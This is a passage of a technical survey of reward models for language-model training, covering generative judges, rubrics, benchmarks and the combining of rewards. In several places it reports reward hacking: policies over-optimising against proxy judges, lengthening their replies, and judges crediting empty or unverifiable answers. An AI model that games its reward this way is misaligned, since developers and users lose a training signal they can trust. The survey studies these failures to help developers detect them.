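The differences between human and AI labels in the first two rows are too small to be meaningful. Correcting for summary length lowered the two summarization win rates to 61% and 59%. The AI labels' lead on harmlessness may be partly due to noise in Anthropic's human labels. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because PaLM 2 is long out of date and developers routinely use language models to label preference data.

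The reward model trained on AI labels for summaries matched held-out human choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels, yet people liked summaries from the two resulting policies equally. A difference of a few points in accuracy on comparisons can therefore be a poor guide to how useful a reward model will be in training.

The instructions also affected how often PaLM 2 agreed with human choices. On summaries, giving detailed instructions and asking the model to reason before choosing raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%. Detailed instructions gave mixed results for helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding eight worked examples to the summary instructions cut agreement to 69.8%, perhaps because the model could already do the task without them and the examples interfered.

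Lee and colleagues also tried a version with no separate reward model. A language model read each response during training and rated it from 1 to 10. The team used the probability of every possible rating:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the model gave 60% probability to a rating of 7 and 40% to a rating of 8, the score would be 7.4. The team then rescaled scores to run from −1 to 1. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same labeller. A likely reason is that the reward model had been trained only on responses from the starting policy. The drawback of direct scoring is that a full language model has to score every response in the run.

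### How DeepSeek-GRM reaches a score

Anthropic and Google both wrote their standards by hand, one set for each task. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to write its own criteria for each prompt. Their model, DeepSeek-GRM, has 27 billion parameters and is built on Google's Gemma 2.

In one of the paper's examples, a student asks for revision notes on behavioural neuroscience, explained through analogies. Given the request and two answers, DeepSeek-GRM wrote four weighted criteria: depth of the analogies (30%), coverage of the course (30%), clarity (20%) and appeal (20%). It then wrote a critique of each answer, describing the first as thorough but the second as having more creative analogies. It scored the first 8 out of 10 and the second 9, which matched the human preference for the second.

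The developer's program reads only the final scores. The weights are part of the text that the model takes into account when it writes an overall score, and the program does not multiply anything by them. The same format works for a single response or a long list of responses.

Principles help only if they suit the prompt. In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write principles for judging a set of difficult chat comparisons. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. When the team kept only principles that had led to correct judgements, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 77.8%, and Gemma's rose from 59.1% to 68.0% with the same filter. Developers can't use this filter in practice because it requires knowing the right answers, but the experiment suggests that a model could gain from learning to write better principles.

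Training began with imitation of an earlier DeepSeek model's judgements. That model judged each set of responses three times, and the team kept the judgements that agreed with the known preference. The team dropped the sets that the model judged correctly every time, since they were too easy to teach much. For some examples, the team told the model the preferred response in advance. This produced more correct judgements, but the critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning problems.

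Reinforcement learning came next, with this rule for two or more responses:

reward = 1, if the best response gets the highest score

reward = −1, otherwise

A tie for first place therefore counts as a failure. Scores of 9 and 2 earn the same reward as scores of 6 and 5, so the judge is not trained on how large the gap should be. The reward also does not depend on the criteria or the critique. A judgement that picks the right response for a confused reason earns the full reward, so accurate scores do not guarantee sound explanations. The team used a strong KL penalty because, with a weaker one, the judge tended to fail on whole categories of comparison.

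Removing the criteria-writing step lowered the model's average accuracy across four sets of tests from 69.9% to 67.5%.

### Adding up repeated judgements

A scalar reward model gives the same response the same score every time. DeepSeek-GRM can write different criteria and reach different scores each time it runs, so a developer can collect several judgements and add them up. Suppose it judges responses A and B three times:

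| Response | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 8 | 21 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 6 | 19 |

A wins, although the first judgement preferred B. Adding the scores also allows finer distinctions, because three judgements give totals from 3 to 30. The team shuffles the responses before each judgement so that neither benefits from always appearing first.

In one real case from the paper, the judge compared two short programs for calculating a number sequence. One was correct and the other added an extra term. In the first judgement, the judge found a mistake in both programs and gave each 8. In the next two, it identified the correct program and scored it 9 to 5 and 10 to 7, so the correct program won by 27 to 20 overall. Repetition helped here because the first error was random. If a judge misunderstands a subject in the same way every time, adding its scores doesn't correct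 the mistake.

With random sampling, one judgement averaged 67.9% accuracy, eight averaged 70.6% and 32 averaged 71.0%, so most of the gain came from the first eight. A single judgement without random sampling scored 69.9%. Two scalar baselines built on the same Gemma model with compatible data scored 68.6% and 69.0%. Liu and colleagues raised the 32-judgement result to 72.8% by training a scalar model to recognise bad judgements and dropping the worst half before adding up the scores.

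These averages combine very different results on different tasks. On problems with checkable answers, DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8% and the better scalar baseline scored 66.7%. Using 32 judgements raised DeepSeek-GRM's score only to 60.4%. On the programming part of that test, it scored 50.1%, about the same as guessing, while the scalar model scored 68.8%. But on pairs that tested harmlessness, DeepSeek-GRM scored 76.1% and the same scalar model scored 51.0%.

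When the team supplied the correct answer, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on checkable problems rose to 91.6%. It could compare a response with a known solution, but often could not solve the problem itself. Longer reasoning should help it do so. On a sample of comparisons that included mathematics and code, DeepSeek-R1 reached 95.6% on the reasoning problems, well above DeepSeek-GRM's 83.8% on the full set. R1 did much worse on safety, so extra reasoning does not improve every kind of judgement.

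### Familiar and unfamiliar data

DeepSeek's comparison changed both the judgement format and the training method. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test of how well scalar and generative models generalise, training both on the same samples of 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons. The scalar model did better on new examples from the same collection, but the generative model did better on RewardBench, whose comparisons came from elsewhere.

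The team's explanation is that a language model overfits easily when it learns to produce a score, because the training signal is strong and simple. A generative model has to read instructions and two responses together and then predict a word. This task is harder and noisier, which may push the model to learn something more general. The researchers call the result preliminary.

GRAM generates only a single letter, A or B, to indicate the better response, so the experiment can't show that written reasons improve generalisation. It suggests that keeping a language model's usual way of producing text may help by itself.

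GRAM's own training adds two steps. The model first learns to write pairs of responses to prompts, which requires no preference labels. It then learns to pick the better response from labelled pairs, but with the target set at 90% instead of certainty. Wang and colleagues show that this amounts to adding a term to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) + 0.1 × (score of chosen − score of rejected)

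The scores are the model's internal scores for the two letters. The first term rewards a larger gap between them, and the second adds a penalty that grows with the gap. The loss is lowest when the gap is about 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence. GRAM, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 11.0 points higher on RewardBench than a standard scalar model and 5.1 points higher than a standard generative one. By subtraction, using a generative model accounts for about six points of the improvement over the scalar model, and GRAM's training method accounts for the rest.

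### Training specialists before one general judge

Judging mathematics requires checking each step, while judging safety requires recognising what a user is trying to do. Developers usually train a general-purpose judge on a mixture of subjects. In *RM-OPD* (October 2026), Su, Pan and colleagues measured how widening this mixture affected a seven-billion-parameter judge's performance on RewardBench.

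| Training | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| RM-OPD, all three subjects | 84.1% | 95.8% | 95.0% |

Training on mathematics made the model better at judging code but worse at safety than before, and training on each later subject undid some of the improvement in mathematics. The researchers attribute this to interference, in which weight changes that reduce errors in one subject can increase them in another. A reward that depends only on the final choice makes the problem worse, because it doesn't show which part of a long critique was wrong.

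RM-OPD first trains a separate judge for each subject. A new model then learns from all three by on-policy distillation, which means that it writes its own judgements and a specialist corrects them. The specialist for that subject calculates how likely it would have been to write each token, and the training signal is

signal = ln P(token, specialist) − ln P(token, new model)

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the new model gives it 0.1, the signal is 1.39 and training makes the token more likely. A negative signal makes it less likely. The new model therefore gets feedback on every token of its critique.

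Mathematical critiques are long, so they supplied 63% of the training tokens, while safety critiques supplied 15%. Su and colleagues therefore gave more weight to each token from subjects with shorter critiques. Without this weighting, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety. The team could also show the specialists written criteria that the new model did not see, so that it learned them through the corrections. This raised average accuracy by 1.7 points and lengthened judgements from about 3,500 tokens to 4,400.

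Across 12 sets of comparisons, the finished judge averaged 79.5%, while the specialists averaged 79.1% on their own subjects. This is good evidence that the losses from mixed training can be avoided, at least for small models, though the method requires three extra judges and therefore more computation.

The results were less consistent outside mathematics, code and safety. On ordinary chat, RM-OPD raised the starting model's score from 59.4% to 61.0%, while mixed training lowered it to 58.1%. On creative writing, RM-OPD beat mixed training by 5.3 points at finding the best of several responses, but scored lower at choosing between two (65.0% against 67.7%).

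### Rubrics written for each prompt

A rubric splits a broad request into separate questions. If a tenant asks for a letter of under 100 words about a broken boiler, one question might be whether the letter is under 100 words, and another whether it is about the boiler. The judge answers each question yes, partly or no, and the letter earns all, half or none of that question's weight.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer | Points |
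|---|---|---|---|
| Says what is wrong and when it started | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Asks for a repair by a stated date | 3 | Partly | 1.5 |
| Is firm but polite | 2 | Yes | 2 |

The letter earns 6.5 of 8 points, or 0.81. This is the scoring method in Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. They had GPT-5 write each rubric from the prompt alone, so the same criteria apply to every response to that prompt. DeepSeek-GRM reads the responses before writing its criteria, which lets it focus on how they differ, but the criteria can change from one judgement to the next.

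Weng and colleagues combine the rubric score with two others. A short program checks exact requirements, such as the word limit, and a language model gives the whole response a mark out of 10, because a letter can meet every criterion and still read like a list of demands. In their tests, the reward is the average of the three scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the letter is short enough and gets 7 out of 10 overall, its reward is (0.81 + 1 + 0.7) / 3, or 0.84.

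On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, this method raised the accuracy of one open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 80.0% to 85.1%. An older and weaker model improved from 66.3% to 78.1% and gained most on prompts with precise instructions. Some of the improvement may have come from GPT-5's knowledge of what a good answer needs, which reached the weaker judges through the rubrics.

Rubrics written by language models still leave out much of what experts consider important. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, compared generated rubrics with expert ones for 1,500 prompts, some of them medical. The generated rubrics covered between 41% and 57% of the experts' criteria, depending on the generation method and which model checked for matches. Starting with broad headings and dividing them into smaller questions gave the best coverage. The experts' rubrics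 also left out some valid criteria that the generated ones included.

Language models can misapply even good criteria. Qian and colleagues edited correct responses to break known criteria, then asked two language models to identify exactly which criteria each response broke. The models succeeded in 11% to 42% of cases, depending on the kind of edit and how they worked through the rubric. The test is strict because one wrong answer anywhere in the rubric counts as failure, while a total score can still be roughly right despite a few such errors. Showing the models the broad heading above each criterion improved the results in every setting.

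Weights mattered much less, since reweighting the same criteria changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Developers improving rubrics should probably fix missing criteria and unreliable judgements before adjusting the weights.

### Weaknesses of written judgements

The most obvious weakness is the amount of computation required. The longer RM-OPD judgements average 4,400 tokens, so settling one comparison with 32 of them would take around 140,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues point out that eight judgements can run at the same time with little extra delay, but they still use eight times the computation of one. Rubrics written in advance save some work, though a judge that considers ten criteria separately has to run ten times for each response.

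Developers can also do most of the work in advance, as Anthropic and Google did, by using written instructions to produce AI labels and then training a scalar model on them to do the scoring. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. But developers then can't change the standard without training the model again.

Order bias affects any judge that reads two responses together. Lee and colleagues showed PaLM 2 models the same pairs of summaries in both orders. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 18% of pairs, and the smallest version did so in 56%. In these cases, the large model usually favoured the first summary, while the smallest nearly always favoured the second. The team averaged the judgements from both orders. This removes the bias, but when a judge picks the same position both times,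 the average is close to a tie and the reward model learns very little from the pair. Scoring each response alone avoids the problem, but the judge can no longer compare the two directly.

Criteria can sound sensible without measuring what matters for the task. Qian and colleagues favoured criteria that separated strong responses from weak ones and on which different judges agreed, but nearly 18% of those selected did not fit the task. Removing unsuitable criteria before selection solved that problem, but the resulting rubrics still identified the preferred response in only about half of the pairs.

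A criterion may also require something the judge cannot check. In one of DeepSeek's examples, a user complains that an assistant's cryptocurrency prices are wrong. One reply admits that it has no live data, and the other lists new prices. DeepSeek-GRM wrote a criterion for accurate live prices and gave the second reply credit for meeting it, although the model could not look the prices up. It still preferred the honest reply overall because of its other criteria. The benchmark counts this preference as an error because its label favours the list of prices, but the label seems more mistaken than the model's preference.

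A judge can also approve an empty answer, most likely when the criteria mainly list faults to avoid, because an empty answer contains no harmful advice, false statements or rude remarks. Adding up separate scores can hide the problem. A blank reply to the tenant would get a reward of 0.33 for meeting the word limit, even with zero for everything else. Developers can guard against this by requiring some useful content before any other criterion counts, and by testing the judge on blank and stock replies before training. Bai and colleagues note that an assistant that always answered "I don't know" would be harmless but useless, and they kept human comparisons for helpfulness in the training data.

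## Testing whether a reward model works across tasks

Developers who release a general-purpose reward model usually publish its scores on several benchmarks. These scores are reasonable for making a shortlist, but they are a much weaker guide to how good a policy trained with the reward model will be. Anyone deciding whether a reward model is general enough for a particular purpose will need to run their own tests.

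### A procedure for testing the claim

Suppose a housing charity wants to train an assistant that drafts letters to landlords, explains tenancy rules and declines to help anyone harass a neighbour. The charity could test a reward model in five steps:

1. List the kinds of request the assistant will get, and write down what a good reply to each looks like.
2. Collect new prompts of each kind, and generate the replies with the policy that the charity plans to train.
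3. Have people compare the replies, or check them against known answers, and calculate the reward model's accuracy separately for each kind of request.
4. Use the reward model for best-of-n sampling, and have people compare its picks with replies picked at random.
5. Train the policy against the reward model for a short time, and have people compare its replies with those it wrote before training.

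New prompts matter because the reward model, or the language model it was built on, may have trained on a public benchmark. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* limited this risk by using only benchmarks released after its base model, or at most a month before. The replies should come from the charity's own policy because that is the text the reward model will have to score. Two hundred comparisons of each kind are enough to find a serious weakness, but too few to tell which of two good models is better. If the reward model agrees with the judges on 70% of them, the margin of error is about six points.

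A reward model's lowest category score deserves the most attention. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that reward models' scores on their weaker categories predicted the quality of the trained policies better than their average scores did. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training.

Only the reward model should vary between training runs. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which every policy trains for 100 steps with the same prompts, starting weights, settings and amount of generated text. Evaluators that played no part in the training then measured the results. Using the reward models for this might have shown only that the scores had risen.

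### What the main benchmarks measure

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Its four sections cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Some pairs are easy, such as a reply from GPT-4 Turbo and one from the far weaker Alpaca 7B. In the difficult chat section, some of the worse responses are polished answers to a slightly different question. Each coding pair has a correct program and one with a bug. In mathematics, the better answer is a human-written reference and the worse one is a model's mistake, so a reward model could get some pairs right by detecting which answer a human wrote.

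Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) designed *RMB* to cover a wider range of everyday requests. They sorted about 3,200 prompts from real users into 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, and collected responses from 14 language models. GPT-4 Turbo listed five features that a good answer to each prompt should have, then scored the responses on a five-point scale. When people judged 200 of the resulting response pairs, they agreed with GPT-4 Turbo 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness. RMB also has a best-of-n test, which a reward model passes only if it scores the best response above every other response in a list.

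Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in two parts. The first consists of 16,038 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models. The second measures correctness, using 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses from the same model, and a program can check which are right. The mistakes are therefore ones a language model made naturally, and the right and wrong answers have a similar style.

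*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, and the method of telling them apart depends on the subject. For example, programs check whether responses follow precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A section called Ties has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring red to green.

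| Benchmark | What decides the better response | Score from guessing | Top score in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly known errors, with manual checks | 50% | ArmoRM, 89.0% |
| RMB | GPT-4 Turbo's scores | 50% for pairs, lower for lists | GPT-4o, 73.8% |
| PPE, preferences | Visitors' votes | 50% | A panel of language models, 68.6% |
| PPE, correctness | Automatic checks | 50% | Athene-RM-70B, 69% |
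| RewardBench 2 | Different checks for each subject | 25% for most sections | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters), 84.1% |

The percentages are not comparable between rows. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, partly because they had to pick from four responses instead of two. Overall scores also hide large differences between skills. The Skywork model in the last row scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but 66.3% on precise instructions.

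In 2026, Weng and colleagues' rubric-based method scored 85.1% on RewardBench 2, the highest result discussed here. That is one point above the Skywork model, but the two teams ran their tests separately, so the gap is weak evidence that the rubric-based method is better.

### Why Skywork's reward model beat GPT-4o on only one benchmark

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar reward model with 27 billion parameters, led the RewardBench ranking in October 2024. In their paper on DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek compared the Skywork model's published results with those of GPT-4o, a general language model prompted to act as a judge.

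| Test | Skywork | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 94.1% | 86.7% |
| RMB | 60.2% | 73.8% |
| PPE, preferences | 56.6% | 67.1% |
| PPE, correctness | 56.6% | 57.6% |

Memorised prompts do not explain the Skywork model's high score on RewardBench. RewardBench's maintainers warned Skywork that about 5,000 of its training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. According to *Skywork-Reward*, the team removed them and retrained the model, and its score rose from 93.8% to 94.3%. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference.

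A developer can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on its questions. Skywork compared its datasets and eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores, which favours choices that suit RewardBench. The team later got a version to 96.8% but did not release it at the time, partly because it needed more testing. They said it was unclear whether such high scores reflected overfitting or a better reward for training.

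The kinds of comparison also matter. Skywork's training data resembled RewardBench's sections: it paired refusals with dangerous answers and included well-written responses that contained specific errors. Nearly two-thirds of its largest group of comparisons concerned mathematics or code. RMB covers many more everyday requests, so the reward model had to extrapolate further. But this can't fully explain the larger model's score, because Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data and scored 69.3% on RMB, nine points more than the larger model. The larger model's base or training run must also have contributed.

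The benchmarks also define quality differently. GPT-4 Turbo judged which RMB responses were better, and GPT-4o, from the same developer, may favor similar responses. That would not explain GPT-4o's lead on PPE preferences, where people voted, but its lead shrank to one point when programs checked which answers were right. The Skywork model also did well on RewardBench 2, scoring 75.8% to Claude Opus 4's 76.5%. The Skywork model seems to have been better at catching definite mistakes than at predicting which of two acceptable replies people would like.

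RewardBench would be a poor way for the housing charity to choose between these two judges of letters, because a letter can have no mistakes and still be the wrong one to send.

### How well benchmark scores predict the trained policy

Frick and colleagues tested reward models by training policies with them. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and had nine reward models score them. For each reward model, they used DPO to train a copy of Llama to prefer the highest-scoring response over another drawn from the rest. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' responses without knowing which model wrote each one.

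The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216 on the site's rating scale, compared with 1178 for the original Llama. That gap implies that people would prefer the new policy about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement, including the Skywork model from the last section, whose policy scored 1173.

Accuracy on the human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of up to 0.80 when the team gave most weight to each reward model's weaker categories. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. However, the team had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, and correlations are unreliable within such a narrow range. The result is good evidence that RewardBench no longer distinguished among the best reward models, but not that a higher score makes a reward model worse.

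Benchmark scores predict the results of best-of-n sampling better. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose from 16 responses to each question in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark gave larger best-of-n improvements in code and mathematics. Best-of-n sampling resembles a benchmark test because in both the reward model ranks finished responses and the policy does not change.

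The relationship was much weaker in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu 3 policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not help at all, because they came from a different line of models. For example, a reward model built on Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 worked badly for Tulu, even though Tulu also descends from Llama 3.1. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

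Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own base model using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. Their results leave out any later decline from over-optimisation because they reported the best checkpoint from each run.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, also found a weak relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement of policies trained against it. They trained four small policies against 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They used ArmoRM instead of people to measure improvement, but saw similar trends with a GPT model as the judge. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, had a rank correlation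 of 0.37 with PPO results. This was better than the 0.03 and 0.14 of two similar benchmarks, but still too low for choosing a reward model.

Generative reward models that do better on held-out comparisons are also not always better for training a policy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work in which judges that reasoned before answering always beat those that did not on held-out comparisons. Their advantage shrank, and often reversed, when developers used them to train a policy.

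### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks responses correctly, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a bad, a fair or a good response. One reward model ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Another scores them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, which puts the bad response above the fair one. The good response scores 0.01 above the average under the first model and 0.47 above it under the second, so the less accurate model pushes the policy towards the good response more than 40 times as hard.

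*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model's scores for the policy's responses vary too little. The same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models is right for every policy.

Shang and colleagues found that some mistakes can even help. In their simplified setting, the push on a response during training is

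push = probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the best response has a true quality of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. The policy generates the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time.

| Reward given to the mediocre response | Average reward | Push on the best response | Push on the mediocre response |
|---|---|---|---|
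| 0.8, which is correct | −0.62 | 0.016 | 0.284 |
| −1, which is wrong | −0.98 | 0.020 | −0.004 |

With perfectly accurate rewards, the policy moves towards the mediocre response almost 18 times as fast as towards the best one, because it writes the mediocre response much more often. It can then get stuck there for a very long time. With the reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight to the best one.

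The proof covers a single prompt and a much simpler model than a real policy, but Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When they gave half the reward for following one instruction, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. When they rewarded only responses that followed both, it could learn both. The result depended on the pair of instructions, and in some cases giving half the reward worked better.

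Other mistakes have little effect on training. If a reward model scores a bad response too high but still below the policy's average, training will usually make that response less likely anyway. Shang and colleagues proposed a version of accuracy that ignores such mistakes. It usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though still not well.

A reward model's most damaging mistakes are among the highest-scoring responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares patterns of error in theory and simulation. When a reward model was inaccurate near the top of its range, the policy's results looked acceptable at first but collapsed as the policy moved further from its starting point. A benchmark made mostly of average responses would reveal little of this problem.

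### How over-optimisation shows during training

A short training run can show whether a reward model works at first, but a longer one may still over-optimise. The standard measurements come from Gao and colleagues, whose stand-in for people was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. When they used reinforcement learning against reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, the true score followed this curve:

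true quality gained = d(a − b ln d)

As in the best-of-n formula, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants. Quality peaks where ln d = a/b − 1 and falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n sampling. The formula does not hold very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

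Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons raised the true score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Policy size mattered less than the team expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both reached their highest true score at almost the same KL divergence.

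Later experiments have found over-optimisation with newer and larger models. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall when a language model scored answers against written rubrics, with policies of up to 8 billion parameters. In a medical run, the true score on unfamiliar questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score for the same answers had kept rising, to 72%. In a science run, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

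True quality may not rise even at the start of training. In the legal-reasoning run that *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes, the reward used for training climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while a separate measure of true quality stayed near zero. Answers grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit.

The clearest warning is therefore a rising reward with flat or falling ratings from people. The charity could ask people to compare a sample of replies from every few dozen steps with replies from the original policy, and keep the version they like best. Between these checks, it could score the replies with a second reward model trained on different comparisons, as Bai and colleagues did, and see whether the gap between the two models' scores widens. Best-of-n sampling is an even easier check and can give a warning before training starts. When Frick and colleagues used reward models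 to choose from up to 32 programs, many of the models eventually chose worse programs as the number of options grew.

An increase in reply length is easy to measure but harder to interpret, because longer replies can be better. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average reply of an 8-billion-parameter model, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, and also made the model better at chat. The paper's method, which reduces the reward for long replies, raised the model's score on a set of difficult requests from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average reply of 1,178 tokens. Most of the extra length under ordinary training was therefore unnecessary. If the charity's letters get longer, people should compare new and old letters of similar length before the team counts the higher reward as an improvement.

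## Combining general and task-specific rewards in one training run

In 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, both described reward systems that check answers with a program where possible and use a learned judge for the rest, rather than a general-purpose reward model for everything. Combining the two kinds of reward is difficult because both change the same policy.

### Four prompts and their rewards

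Suppose a training run includes these four prompts:

- In how many ways can five people sit at a round table, if rotations count as the same?
- Write a function that takes a list of room bookings and returns the ones that overlap.
- Summarise this eight-page building inspection in three sentences.
- My father has dementia and I keep losing my temper with him. Am I a bad son?

The first task has one right answer, 24. If the policy has to write its final answer in a set format, a program can find it and award 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. For the second, a program runs the function on test cases. Both of these are verifiable rewards. For the summary, a program can count the sentences, but checking whether it kept the important findings requires a judge, either a narrow scorer trained on summaries or a general one with a rubric. No program can check the reply to the son, so a general-purpose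 reward model would score how kind, honest and useful it is, and a separate safety score would cover the risk to the father.

The simplest way to route prompts is to label them before training. The developer stores each prompt with the name of its reward and any known answer or tests, and the training program calls the matching scorer. DeepSeek divided its prompts similarly in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Rules checked responses to mathematics problems with fixed answers, test cases checked code, and a reward model scored the other responses. If a question had a known answer that could be worded in many ways, the reward model judged whether the response matched it. For creative writing, it judged the response without a reference answer.

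DeepSeek preferred rule-based rewards wherever possible because they are hard to manipulate, but they cover only what the rules check. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with one reward for correct answers and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags. The model reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages, which neither reward penalised.

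A single label does not suit the inspection summary, because a program can check its length but not its content. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) routes each criterion separately instead of the whole prompt. The system was built at Huawei for questions about images. For criteria a program can check, a language model extracts a value from the response and a program compares it with the correct value. The extracting model is not given the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of extracting one from the response. A language model judges the remaining criteria without the image, because with the image it might work out the answer itself and credit the response for something it did not contain.

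The team trained the same model on three datasets, once with this system and once with ordinary verifiable rewards. With this system, the average score across 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher, a modest gain. The team used the same benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint for each method, so both methods' scores are probably a little too high.

### What developers have published

The technical reports *Kimi K2.5* (Moonshot, 2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) describe their rewards in some detail. The table compares these rewards with those of DeepSeek's earlier system.

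| Report | Checked by rule or test | Scored by a learned model | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Mathematics and code | Free-form answers and creative writing | None described |
| *Kimi K2.5* | Results of reasoning and agent tasks, most visual tasks, length | Chat, and the work of coding and search agents | Several, to suit different contexts |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Tasks with a simple rule or test | Tasks that are hard to check | Guide the learned judge |

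A rule can give partial credit. When Kimi counts objects in a picture, its reward depends on how far its count is from the right number. When it copies text from an image, the reward depends on how many edits would correct the copy.

Moonshot also applies learned judges on top of verified results. A coding agent whose program passes its tests can still get a lower reward for ignoring an instruction or giving the user too much detail. The judges follow Moonshot's "internal value criteria", and Moonshot uses several rubrics to make it harder for the policy to exploit any one of them.

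DeepSeek's R1, in 2025, used separate scalar reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek's newer system no longer uses scalar reward models in this stage of training. Instead, the policy itself judges responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to judge and to answer. DeepSeek says this makes scoring robust with only a small set of human annotations, but its description of the method doesn't compare it with a scalar model. A policy that judges its own work may also miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

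OpenAI gives a less specific list in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where it says its reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. OpenAI does not explain in the post how it scores or weights each of these.

### Putting scores on one scale

A mathematics check might award 0 or 1, while a reward model gives chat replies anything from −5 to 15. Without an adjustment, the chat scores would have far more influence on the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek and Huawei used, deals with part of this problem. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage:

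advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If half of the answers to the seating problem are right, the right ones get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones get −1. If four replies to the son score 2, 4, 6 and 8, their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The two prompts now have a similar influence, and doubling all the chat scores would not change the advantages. The drawback is that four replies scoring 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 would get almost the same advantages as those scoring 2, 4, 6 and 8, even though differences that small may be noise.

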